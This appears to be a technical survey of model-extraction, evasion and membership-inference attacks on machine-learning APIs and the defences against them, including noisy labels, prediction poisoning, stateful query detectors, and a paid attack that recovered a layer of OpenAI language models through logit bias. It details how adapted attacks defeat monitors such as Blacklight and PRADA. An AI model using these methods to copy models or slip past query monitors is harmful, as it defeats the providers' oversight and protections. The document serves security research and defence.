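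A simpler attack is to train a surrogate on both the queries and their counterfactuals. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* reports that this method produces accurate and faithful copies even with few queries. *DualCF* (2022) points out that the surrogate can put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose a filter's boundary lies at *s* = 0.35, and the attacker has a blocked message at 0.95 and its counterfactual at 0.34. A surrogate that puts its boundary halfway between them will place it at about 0.65. The attacker can correct this by asking for the counterfactual of the counterfactual. This new point lies just on the blocked side, at perhaps 0.36, so the attacker knows the boundary is between 0.34 and 0.36.

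*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses exact counterfactuals to copy decision trees so that each copy gives the same output as the target on every input. The attack also works on ensembles, which combine the votes of many trees, and takes fewer queries than earlier methods. Tramèr and colleagues had suspected that ensembles would resist extraction better than single trees. No comparable guarantee exists for neural networks.

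### Gradients

Another common kind of explanation shows which parts of an input mattered most, for example by highlighting pixels in an image. Many of these explanations are computed from the gradient, which measures how much the model's output changes when each feature changes slightly. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so a single explanation that returns the gradient reveals them all.

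*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends this to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In the earlier filter with an extra neuron that outputs *c* − *s* − 0.2 when this is positive, the gradient is (2, 1) where the neuron is off and (1, 2) where it is on. Subtracting the first from the second gives the neuron's weights, (−1, 1). An attacker who sees only labels can't do this subtraction.

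The attack runs a binary search along a random line for each place where the gradient changes, and each change reveals one neuron's weights up to sign. It then finds the signs by solving linear equations. For *h* neurons, this takes on the order of *h* log *h* queries, regardless of the number of inputs, *d*. Without gradients, the attacker would need at least on the order of *d*·*h* outputs, because each one provides only one number.

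Milli and colleagues also trained surrogates to match both the outputs and the gradients of larger networks. A surrogate for a convolutional digit classifier reached 95 per cent accuracy with ten gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. For a similar network on CIFAR-10, gradients cut the number of queries from 10,000 to 100. Smoothing the gradients to make clearer pictures did not protect the networks from being copied. For two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

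These savings are partly due to the size of each answer. A gradient for a digit image contains at least 784 numbers, so ten gradients contain about as many numbers as 1,000 answers with ten scores each. A provider that counts only queries will underestimate how much information it reveals.

### One layer of a commercial language model

A language model is also a classifier. Given some text, it picks the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In the last step, it multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix, the projection layer, to get a raw score, or logit, for each token. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, *h* is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

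Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference to recover the layer. With three tokens and *h* = 2, the three logits from any prompt form a point on the same plane. Two prompts are enough to find the plane, and a third adds no new direction. For a real model, the attacker collects full lists of logits until new ones stop adding directions. The number of directions equals *h*, and the directions give the projection matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

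OpenAI's API returned only the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker could use the bias to push four unlikely tokens into the top five, alongside the token that was already likeliest. If a token with a bias of 20 then had a log probability 8 above that of the originally likeliest token, its true logit was 12 below that token's. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave one full list of logits.

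With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models:

| Model | *h* | Cost of finding *h* | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that every value of *h* was correct. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. As one defence, the paper suggests refusing queries that ask for both a bias and probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

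Removing the probabilities doesn't stop the attack if users can still adjust token biases. The attacker can use binary search to find how much bias makes the model pick a given token. That point is a decision boundary, with the model's chosen token as the label. The best version of this attack needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returns probabilities. All the attacks in the paper fail without the bias. Some customers use it to control what the model writes, though a list of forbidden tokens could serve some of the same purposes.

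Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer. They saw no obvious way to extract earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the one they had. But no one had previously extracted precise information about a deployed language model's weights through an API, and the attack used two features that had seemed harmless.

### Measuring confidence with labels

Privacy attacks are a good test of whether labels can replace scores. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal that they had cancer. Most early attacks relied on scores, because models tend to give higher confidence scores to inputs they were trained on.

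*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) uses the distance to the boundary instead. For a logistic regression, the two measures are equivalent. The empty message in the earlier example had a score of 0.31, which corresponds to a weighted sum of −0.8. Its distance from the boundary is the size of this sum divided by the length of the weight vector, or 0.8/√5 ≈ 0.36. Neural networks have no exact formula for this distance, but *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) confirmed that training inputs typically lie farther from the boundary than other inputs.

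For images, Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary with HopSkipJump. For other data, they added random noise to the input many times and counted how often the label stayed the same. They guessed that an input was in the training data if its distance was large enough or its label stable enough. The table compares the accuracy of these guesses with the accuracy of an attack that uses confidence scores. The baseline uses a single label and classes an input as training data if the model classifies it correctly. Half of the inputs were in the training data, so random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

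| Dataset | Baseline | Scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The label-only attack did about as well as the score-based attack on the first three datasets and a few points worse on the next two. On Adult, it did no better than the baseline. A label can't contain more information than the score it comes from, so where the label-only attack did slightly better, the reason is probably its many queries around each input. It needed about 2,500 queries per image, which cost about 25 cents, and 10,000 for the other data. With fewer than 300 queries, adding noise worked better than HopSkipJump. Defences that alter the scores but leave the labels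 unchanged made the score-based attack no better than random guessing, but had no effect on the label-only attack.

However, the target models were unusually easy to attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained them on between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, and the models had overfitted, meaning that they did much better on their training data than on new data. The baseline result for CIFAR-100 implies a difference in accuracy of 67 percentage points between the two. Overfitting also helped the score-based attacks, so the comparison between scores and labels is more reliable than the attacks' accuracy figures.

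Accuracy on an evenly split sample also makes the attack look more useful than it would be in practice. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks identified nearly all the training inputs. At 88 per cent accuracy, the attacks must also have wrongly flagged about 24 per cent of the other inputs. If only one in 100 of the people an attacker checks were in the training data, about 96 per cent of those flagged would be false alarms. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks struggle to identify many training inputs when they must keep false alarms rare.

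Part of the problem is measurement error. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) found that the usual version of HopSkipJump did not find the shortest distance to the decision boundary for more than half of the inputs. Searching towards every other class first and then continuing with the closest one fixed this for almost all of them. The improved attack also identified more training inputs at low false-alarm rates.

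The owner has to change the model's training to stop this attack, because it depends on how the model treats its training data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only two methods consistently reduced the leak: a strong penalty on large weights, and differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the model. Both made the models less accurate, although starting from a model trained on other data recovered much of the lost accuracy. A common remedy for overfitting sometimes increased the leak. Training on shifted copies of each image raised a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on new images from 49.7 to 58.7 per cent, but it also let an attacker who queried the same shifted copies identify training images more reliably than before.

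## Protecting the model by changing the answers

A linear classifier can be attacked for nine cents even when the API hides its scores, so researchers have proposed giving some wrong answers on purpose. Wrong answers slow down copying, and near the boundary they can cancel the advantage an attacker gets from choosing queries. But an attacker who sends enough ordinary inputs can still learn the model, and most of these defences also give wrong answers to honest customers.

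### Flipping labels at random

The simplest defence flips each label with a fixed probability ρ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that this fails whenever ρ is below one half, because the attacker can send each query many times and keep the most common answer. Take a learner that invents its own inputs, needs *q* correctly answered queries and fails with probability at most δ. Their Proposition 1 says that if no input gets a wrong answer with probability above ρ, the attacker can make an equally good copy, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using

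8/(1 − 2ρ)² · *q* · ln(*q*/δ)

queries. For the digit classifier with 64 features, *q* was 900. With ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the first factor is 8/0.2² = 200 and the logarithm is ln(90,000) ≈ 11.4. The attacker therefore repeats each query about 2,280 times and sends about 2.05 million queries in all, which cost $205.

The proof bounds the chance that a majority of *r* answers is wrong by exp(−*r*(½ − ρ)²/2) and picks *r* so that this equals δ/*q*. The chance that any of the *q* votes is wrong is then at most δ, and the learner's own chance of failure adds another δ. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sharper bound, exp(−2*r*(½ − ρ)²), which cuts the number of repeats by a factor of four and the bill to about $51.

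Voting still wastes queries, because the attacker has to become nearly certain of each label before moving on. Dimension coupling, the second query-synthesis algorithm that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested, can handle noisy labels without voting if the attacker knows the flipping rate. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, it copied the same classifier to the same error of 0.0001 using 36,546 queries ($3.65).

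That is not far above the minimum. Without noise, an attacker needs at least 837 one-bit answers. A label that is wrong 40 per cent of the time carries only 0.029 bits, which raises the minimum to about 28,800 queries. The same calculation for other flipping rates shows how little the provider gets in return for its customers' wrong answers:

| Labels flipped | Queries with voting (Proposition 1) | Minimum for any attack | Cost of the minimum |
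|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 128,000 | 1,600 | $0.16 |
| 30% | 513,000 | 7,100 | $0.71 |
| 40% | 2,053,000 | 28,800 | $2.88 |
| 45% | 8,213,000 | 116,000 | $11.60 |

If a two-class API gives the wrong label 50 per cent of the time, its labels are useless to everyone, and above that rate the attacker can reverse them. With more than two classes, taking the most common answer can work even when most answers are wrong. If a ten-class API is wrong 60 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly, it returns the right class 40 per cent of the time and each wrong one about 7 per cent.

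### Giving the same wrong answer again

Voting works only if each repeat gets fresh noise. A provider can prevent this by storing its first answer to each input and returning it whenever that input is repeated. All 2,280 repeats then get the same label, right or wrong. An honest customer who asks again to check a surprising answer also gets the same label.

If a store of past answers looks only for exact matches, the attacker can get around it by sending near-copies of an input. For example, when a linear boundary passes through the origin, multiplying every feature by 1.001 leaves the true label unchanged, but the store finds no match and the API adds new noise. The provider can round inputs before looking them up, which forces the attacker to space the copies further apart. This matters most near the boundary, where a larger step may change the true label. The attacker can also use a learning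 algorithm that never repeats a query. Each input then has its own fixed error, and the errors average out over many different inputs.

### Noise where the attacker looks

Flipping labels everywhere corrupts many answers that would have been of little use to an attacker. In 2014, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed a defence for linear classifiers that puts most of the noise near the boundary. The provider trains a Gaussian distribution of weight vectors such that almost any vector drawn from it classifies well. For each query, the API draws a new vector and returns the label that vector assigns.

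In the example with two weights, the filter's direction was 26.6 degrees. Suppose the API instead draws a direction for each message from a bell curve centred on 26.6 degrees, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, so the boundary shifts by a few degrees from one query to the next. A message 30 degrees from the average boundary almost always gets the right label, while one 0.1 degrees away gets it 51 per cent of the time. An active learner queries closer to the boundary as its estimate improves, so the answers it gets become less reliable as it tries to make that estimate more precise.

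According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the inventors reported no notable loss of accuracy. On 15 datasets, the defence typically made the error in an active learner's estimate of the weights about ten times as large. Chandrasekaran and colleagues then tested the defence against query synthesis. It returned the wrong label for about half of the inputs that dimension coupling generated, sometimes slightly more. Proposition 1 doesn't apply in that case, and neither voting nor dimension coupling recovered the model.

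A much cruder method did. The attacker draws inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ at random from a sphere, asks for their labels *y*ᵢ (+1 or −1), and computes

*v* = Σᵢ *y*ᵢ *x*ᵢ.

The direction of *v* is the estimate of the weights. HopSkipJump averages its probes in the same way to estimate the boundary normal. The method works despite the noise because each label is right more often than wrong, and most random inputs lie far enough from the boundary for the noise to have little effect.

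Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the number of queries this takes is proportional to

*d* · max(1, *d*σ²)/ε²,

up to a logarithm, where σ is the standard deviation of each weight and μ has length 1. The noise enters the formula only once σ exceeds 1/√*d*. At that level a typical drawn vector is about 45 degrees from μ and gives a different label from μ on a quarter of random inputs. Even that much noise roughly doubles the number of queries.

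In the experiments, an error of 0.1 took at most about 10,000 queries ($1) and an error of 0.001 about ten million ($1,000). An error of 0.1 is an angle of 5.7 degrees, so an attacker who spends $1 gets a copy that agrees with the target on about 97 per cent of random inputs. An error of 0.0001, which cost nine cents to reach without the defence, would take about a billion queries by the same formula, or $100,000.

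The defence therefore removes the advantage of choosing queries but does not stop an attacker from learning the model. It helps a provider that fears an exact copy, because the number of queries needed now grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). It does little against an attacker who wants a cheap substitute for the service.

### Boundary differential privacy

*Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, by Zheng, Ye and colleagues, describes a defence of this kind that also works on nonlinear models. A boundary differentially private layer (BDPL) sits between the model and the customer and scrambles labels only within a distance Δ of the boundary. The layer checks whether a query is in this zone by moving one feature at a time up and down by Δ and seeing whether the model's label changes. With Δ = 0.05, a message at *s* = 0.33 and *c* =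 0.1 is in the zone, because raising *s* to 0.38 lifts its score from 0.76 to 0.86, past the threshold of 0.8.

Inside the zone, the layer returns the true label with probability

½ + √(e^(2*b*) − 1)/(2 + 2e^*b*),

where *b* is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more noise. Take any two queries in the zone. After seeing both answers, the attacker's odds that the true labels match must lie between e^(−*b*) and e^*b*. With *b* = 0.01, the odds are at most 1.01 to 1, and the layer flips about 46 per cent of labels in the zone. It also stores its answers, so repeating a query brings nothing new.

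Zheng and colleagues say that this keeps the boundary hidden within the zone however many queries the attacker sends. But the definition compares only two answers at a time. For a dollar, an attacker could send 10,000 different inputs from a small patch of the zone, all on one side of the boundary. About 5,350 of the answers would be right, seven standard deviations above the 5,000 expected from coin flips, so the majority answer would reveal the patch's label.

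Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on logistic regressions and small neural networks, against an attack that uses line searches to find inputs near the boundary. The defence reduced the attacker's copies' agreement with the undefended model by up to 12 percentage points, and by 5 or 6 on the two most complex models. In most cases, customers still received the model's own label more than 80 per cent of the time. In one example, the attacker had used 15,000 queries to raise agreement from 90 to 97 per cent. The defence cancelled that gain but changed 11 per cent of customers' answers. The copy then matched the original model about as often as the paid service did, though the researchers measured the copy on random inputs and the service on real ones.

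*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) treats BDPL as one case of a general trade-off, which appears as a 45-degree line when the provider's performance is plotted against the attacker's. A provider on that line can't make its answers less useful to the attacker without also making them less useful to its customers.

A variant without a fixed zone reduces the noise gradually with distance from the boundary, and it lowered agreement by up to 4 more points on logistic regressions. However, the noise fades slowly. With the settings used in the experiments, the formula still flips 12 per cent of labels at a distance of 1, even though features range only from −1 to 1.

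The layer protected image classifiers less. Against ActiveThief, agreement fell by 4 points for digits and 2.7 for CIFAR-10 when the attacker chose queries near the surrogate's boundary, and by 1.5 points when the attacker picked photographs at random. Customers received unchanged labels just over 90 per cent of the time. Checking every feature of a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 extra runs of the model, so the layer checks only a sample.

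In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked BDPL by repeating queries. Their attacker doubles the number of repeats until the average answer is precise enough, then solves for the weights or trains a surrogate. On all four datasets, the copies agreed with their targets on more than 80 per cent of test data, close to the results without a defence.

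This is weaker evidence against BDPL than it looks. Yan and colleagues set *b* to 1, at which the layer flips only 16 per cent of labels in the zone. At Zheng and colleagues' setting of 0.01, voting would need about 90 times as many repeats. Yan and colleagues also don't mention the stored answers, which would have made the repeats useless. A later survey, *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), concludes only that BDPL fails against this attack without such a store.

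Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, describe a defense that makes near-copies of a query useless too. They study systems that predict costs and return the best decision, such as which videos to recommend, and show that a classifier is a special case. When a prediction lies within a small angle of the region where another decision would be best, the system picks at random from the candidate decisions. It stores the choice for that set of candidates, so every later query with the same candidates gets the same decision, however the attacker varies the input.

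The average loss to users provably grows at most in proportion to the angle. In simulations with an angle of 0.0015 radians, the attacks' error after 3,000 queries was almost zero without the defence and larger with it, though still falling as the number of queries grew. Like the 2014 defence, this one most hindered the attack that concentrated most on the boundary.

Storing answers this way has a weakness when there are only two classes, because only one set of candidates is possible. The whole zone then gets a single label, so the defence only shifts the boundary. An attacker can copy the shifted boundary without encountering any noise, and the copy's error is at most the size of the shift. Elmachtoub and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

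### Poisoning the scores

Some providers want to keep returning confidence scores. Prediction poisoning alters these scores so that a surrogate trained on them learns the wrong lesson. As *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes it, the API returns a weighted average

*y*′ = (1 − α)*f*(*x*) + αη,

where *f*(*x*) is the model's true list of scores and η is a poisoned list. A surrogate learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that best reduces its error. The provider picks η to turn this direction as far as possible from the one that the true scores would give. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaces the original method's approximate search for η with an algorithm that provably finds the best answer to a closely related problem.

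The strength α determines which customers are harmed. Suppose the spam filter gives a message 0.9 for spam and 0.1 for legitimate, and the poisoned list is 0 and 1. With α = 0.4, the API returns 0.54 and 0.46. The label is still spam, but customers who use the scores would wrongly think the message is a borderline case. With α = 0.5, the API returns 0.45 and 0.55, so even customers who use only the label get the wrong answer.

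If a defence distorts the scores but always preserves the top label, an attacker can defeat it by training on the labels alone. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) makes this objection to an earlier defence of this kind. Withholding the scores would protect the model at least as well, without misleading customers who rely on them.

The provider has to change labels to affect a label-only attacker. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which presents a label-only attack designed to get past these defences, reports how they affected the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Prediction poisoning left accuracy unchanged at 91.56 per cent at one setting and reduced it to 89.45 per cent at a stronger one.

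The same comparison includes adaptive misinformation, which gives wrong answers mainly to inputs that look unlike the training data. Its three settings reduced accuracy to 91.23, 89.10 and 85.14 per cent. This method uses wrong answers more effectively, because an attacker without data from the target's domain has to send invented images or unrelated photographs. It offers little protection against an attacker who has realistic inputs.

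### Adding noise to the input

A provider can defend against evasion by adding a little random noise to each input before classifying it, which customers rarely notice. If the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of σ = 0.01, the advertisement at *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.4 is about 27 standard deviations from the filter's boundary, so its label never changes in practice. A message one standard deviation from the boundary gets the wrong label 16 per cent of the time.

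HopSkipJump as published would fail badly under this noise because its probes are too small. At a distance of 10 from an ImageNet photograph, a typical probe moves the image towards or away from the boundary by less than two ten-millionths. With noise of 0.01 in each brightness value, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps, the probability that the returned label comes from a given side of the boundary is within about seven millionths of one half.

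The attacker can counter the provider's noise by using probes of the same size. If the boundary is flat, half of the random variation in each label then comes from the probe, and estimating the normal takes only about twice as many queries as it would without the noise. The binary search also only has to get within about one standard deviation of the boundary, where repeating each query a few times is enough.

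The remaining protection comes mainly from the boundary's curvature. Noise of 0.01 in each of 150,528 values moves an image by a total distance of about 3.9, and over that distance a network's boundary may bend enough to spoil the estimate. How much this slows an attacker depends on the network and can't be calculated by assuming the boundary is flat.

The noise does almost nothing to stop an evasive image that the attacker has already found. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is 0.01. Moving the image another 0.02 past the boundary gives it the wrong label about 98 per cent of the time, and 0.02 is negligible compared with the 0.84 that HopSkipJump reached after 20,000 queries. Noise can even help a spammer who can resend, because a message one standard deviation on the blocked side of the boundary gets through on about one attempt in six.

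For a linear model, adding noise to the input has the same effect as adding noise to the model's internal score. Elmachtoub and colleagues compared adding random noise to the predicted costs with their near-boundary method, which raised the attackers' error more for the same loss to users. If the noise is new for each query, an attacker can also reduce its effect by repeating a query and averaging the answers.

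### Can a defence cost honest users nothing?

General results on learning from noisy labels limit what any of these defences can achieve. Chandrasekaran and colleagues restate two of these results. Let ν be the share of ordinary inputs on which the API's answers differ from the model's own, and let *d* measure the complexity of the model family. For a linear classifier, *d* is roughly the number of features. To come within ε of the model's error rate, a passive learner needs on the order of *d*(ν + ε)/ε² labels, and an active learner needs at least on the order of *d*ν²/ε² in the worst case.

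Without noise, the passive figure is *d*/ε. Wrong answers therefore multiply the queries of an attacker who sends ordinary inputs by

1 + ν/ε.

If customers get a wrong answer once in 100 queries, an attacker needs twice as many queries to make a copy with an error of 1 per cent, and 11 times as many for an error of 0.1 per cent. For 64 features, ignoring constants, the 1 per cent copy goes from 6,400 queries to 12,800, and the 0.1 per cent copy from 64,000 to 704,000, which would cost about $70. If customers never get a wrong answer, the defence doesn't slow the attacker.

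A provider can escape this limit only if attackers behave differently from customers. If attackers send inputs that customers don't, adaptive misinformation can identify them. Attackers may also use many accounts. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) use this second difference in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* to protect generative models, which produce text or images and use random numbers to vary their answers. Attackers here aim at distillation, or training another model on the outputs.

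In this method, the random seed for an answer depends on the meaning of the request and on how many similar requests the account has already made. A single account gets exactly as much variety in its answers as it would without the defence. But if 50 accounts each send a similar question for the third time, all 50 answers come from the same random seed.

In the simplest version, where there are no prompts, the outputs are identical across accounts. An attacker with *K* accounts that each make *T* requests therefore gets only *T* different samples instead of *KT*. The bound on the gap between the student model's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks as 1/√*T* instead of 1/√(*KT*). With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large as it would be if all the samples were different. When users send prompts, the effect depends on how many distinct kinds of request the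 attacker's task involves. Experiments on images, mathematics and programming also produced worse student models.

The claim of no loss holds for a customer with one account. It is consistent with the bounds because an attacker still learns as much from one account's answers as before, and the defence only makes extra accounts less useful. A company whose employees hold separate accounts could notice the repetition, since the method can't distinguish those accounts from a distiller's.

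The idea does not apply to an ordinary classifier, which always returns the same label for a given input and so has no random variation to share between accounts. The attacker gains from a second account by using it to send different inputs, and the provider would have to change some labels to make those answers less informative.

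## Protecting the model by watching the queries

A provider can also leave its answers unchanged and monitor incoming queries for attacks. Detectors catch standard attacks early, sometimes at the second query. But in a 2023 evaluation, attackers who took the detectors into account beat all four that were tested, and attackers who spread their queries over many accounts are harder to spot. Researchers have also used cryptography to argue that, for some kinds of model, no practical monitor can admit ordinary customers and still stop every attacker.

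### What an attack looks like from the provider's side

An attacker running a binary search for the spam filter's threshold sends the same message repeatedly, changing only one feature. Each change is half the size of the previous one, a pattern that ordinary mail doesn't show.

Evasion attacks on images leave an even clearer trace, because they send so many near-duplicates. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that consecutive queries in the ImageNet attacks it examined were 20 to 380 times closer together than two random photographs. Copying attacks can instead produce unusually regular distances between images. Papernot and colleagues' method changes every pixel of a digit by 0.1, so most new images are almost exactly 2.8 units (0.1 × √784) from their source image. An attacker who sends noise or unrelated photographs avoids both patterns, but those inputs look unlike the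 service's normal traffic.

### PRADA

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, look for odd spacing. For each new query from a client, their detector finds the distance to the nearest stored query that received the same label. Honest queries should give distances that roughly follow a bell curve, while invented queries pile up at particular distances. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA discards extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

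*W* = (Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²,

where *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, *x̄* is their average and the *a*ᵢ are fixed constants. *W* is close to 1 for a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold δ.

The table shows how many queries each attack made before it set off the alarm. Tramèr and colleagues' attack starts with 5,000 random inputs and then uses line searches. The last two columns are for Juuti and colleagues' own attacks, one that takes large steps towards random classes and one that changes colours at random.

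| Model and δ | False alarms | Tramèr | Papernot | Large steps | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%* | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The figure marked with an asterisk leaves out a test in which a car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. These legitimate queries are also unusually spaced, and at δ = 0.94 they cause many false alarms.

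Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real or random inputs to invented ones. By then the attacker may already have a useful copy, which closing the account doesn't remove. With only 100 real digits and no invented queries, Juuti and colleagues' large-step attacker built a surrogate that agreed with the target on 82.9 per cent of test digits.

Juuti and colleagues estimate that an attacker could hide from PRADA by adding three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. For Papernot's attack on digits, this would raise the total from 1,600 queries to about 15,900, which would cost $1.59 at Amazon's price. However, they based this estimate on distances they chose rather than on actual images, and they tried to build suitable images but failed.

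Attackers who query with real photographs don't need dummy queries to evade PRADA. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to copying attacks that use natural or generated images, which include the most effective attacks against image classifiers.

### Counting close neighbours

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that looks for near-duplicate queries. A network turns each image into 256 numbers and is trained to give similar numbers to shifted, rotated or brightened versions of the same picture. For each query, the detector computes the average distance between its numbers and those of the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider cancels the account and clears its history.

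Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set if someone sent it as queries. A customer who sent all 50,000 pictures would trigger about 50 false alarms, any one of which could close the account. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate.

The next table shows the average number of times an attack was detected before it produced one adversarial image, which is roughly the number of accounts it would use up. Like HopSkipJump, the NES attack estimates a direction from many nearby queries. The disguised versions alter each image before sending it.

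| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success rate | Queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES, best disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary Attack, same disguise | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Local surrogate, untargeted | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

Both undisguised attacks triggered an alarm about every 51 queries. The detector can't raise alarms more often than that because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The best disguise increased the interval to about 138 queries.

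Whether 97 accounts is a serious obstacle depends on what an account costs. An attacker with a single account could instead wait for the stored queries to expire. Chen and colleagues calculate that this attack would take more than a year if the provider keeps each query for 100 hours. If the provider keeps each customer's last 10,000 queries, the attacker would have to push out the old ones with new queries, which would raise the cost of the attack from about $20 to about $1,500 at Google's price of $1.50 per thousand queries. The detector does not protect against adversarial images that an attacker makes on a surrogate model without querying the target, so Chen and colleagues combine it with adversarial training.

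### Blacklight

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to recognise near-duplicates even when they come from different accounts. It reduces each image to a short fingerprint and compares it with those of all recent queries to the service:

1. Round each brightness value to coarse steps of 50 on the 255-step scale.
2. Write the values in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it, one position at a time. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 windows. (Large images use windows of 50.)
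3. Turn the contents of each window into a number with a secret one-way hash function, which gives unrelated results for even slightly different contents.
4. Keep the 50 highest-ranked numbers as the fingerprint.
5. If more than 25 of them match an earlier fingerprint, refuse to answer.

Rounding removes most of the tiny changes that HopSkipJump relies on. If a change to one value survives rounding, it affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so on average three such changes replace only about one number in the fingerprint.

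Blacklight detected all the standard attacks that Li and colleagues ran on four image datasets, with false alarms for fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate queries. It usually detected an attack after two to seven queries, but needed 19 to 48 for the Boundary Attack, which starts from a distant image. On ImageNet, it flagged HopSkipJump after seven queries on average and rejected 98.3 per cent of the attack's queries. No standard attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

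The 2019 detector flagged less than 2 per cent of attack queries in the same comparison, because it cleared its history after each alarm. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded in 78 to 100 per cent of cases.

The low false-alarm rate comes from tests on datasets of mostly unrelated pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that both detectors may flag stills from a security camera because they are naturally similar. Raising the threshold would prevent these false alarms but let more attacks through. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries a similarity detector can catch at a given false-alarm rate.

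### The 2023 evaluation

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested four detectors: the 2019 detector; Blacklight; PIHA, which also compares image fingerprints; and IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier. They adapted six existing attacks to account for such detectors. The table gives success rates and, in brackets, the average number of queries in successful attacks. In these tests, HopSkipJump had to produce a particular wrong label, while some of the best attacks could produce any wrong label.

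| Detector and data | HopSkipJump, standard | HopSkipJump, adapted | Best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 99% (1,540) |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 50% (27,620) | 100% (10,551) |
| Blacklight, faces | 0% | 77% (31,512) | 100% (7,719) |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 76% (2,811) | 99% (191) |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 0% | 91% (29,998) | 100% (1,892) |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 0% | 100% (985) | 100% (615) |

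At least one adapted attack also beat the 2019 detector almost every time. The detectors failed because their refusals revealed information about which queries counted as too similar. Earlier tests had not included attackers who made good use of this information.

The best attacks against Blacklight in the table also used confidence scores. With labels alone, the best success rate on ImageNet was still 93 per cent, after about 1,000 queries, so withholding scores didn't make Blacklight effective. Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries cost between $1 and $18. Changing the detectors' settings didn't restore the protection. Blacklight did make HopSkipJump more expensive on large images, but the original claim that no attacker could finish an attack was wrong.

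### Testing traffic as a whole

Newer detectors for language models look at what customers ask about, because copying a language model doesn't require near-duplicate prompts. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare a batch of 1,500 prompts with past honest traffic, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

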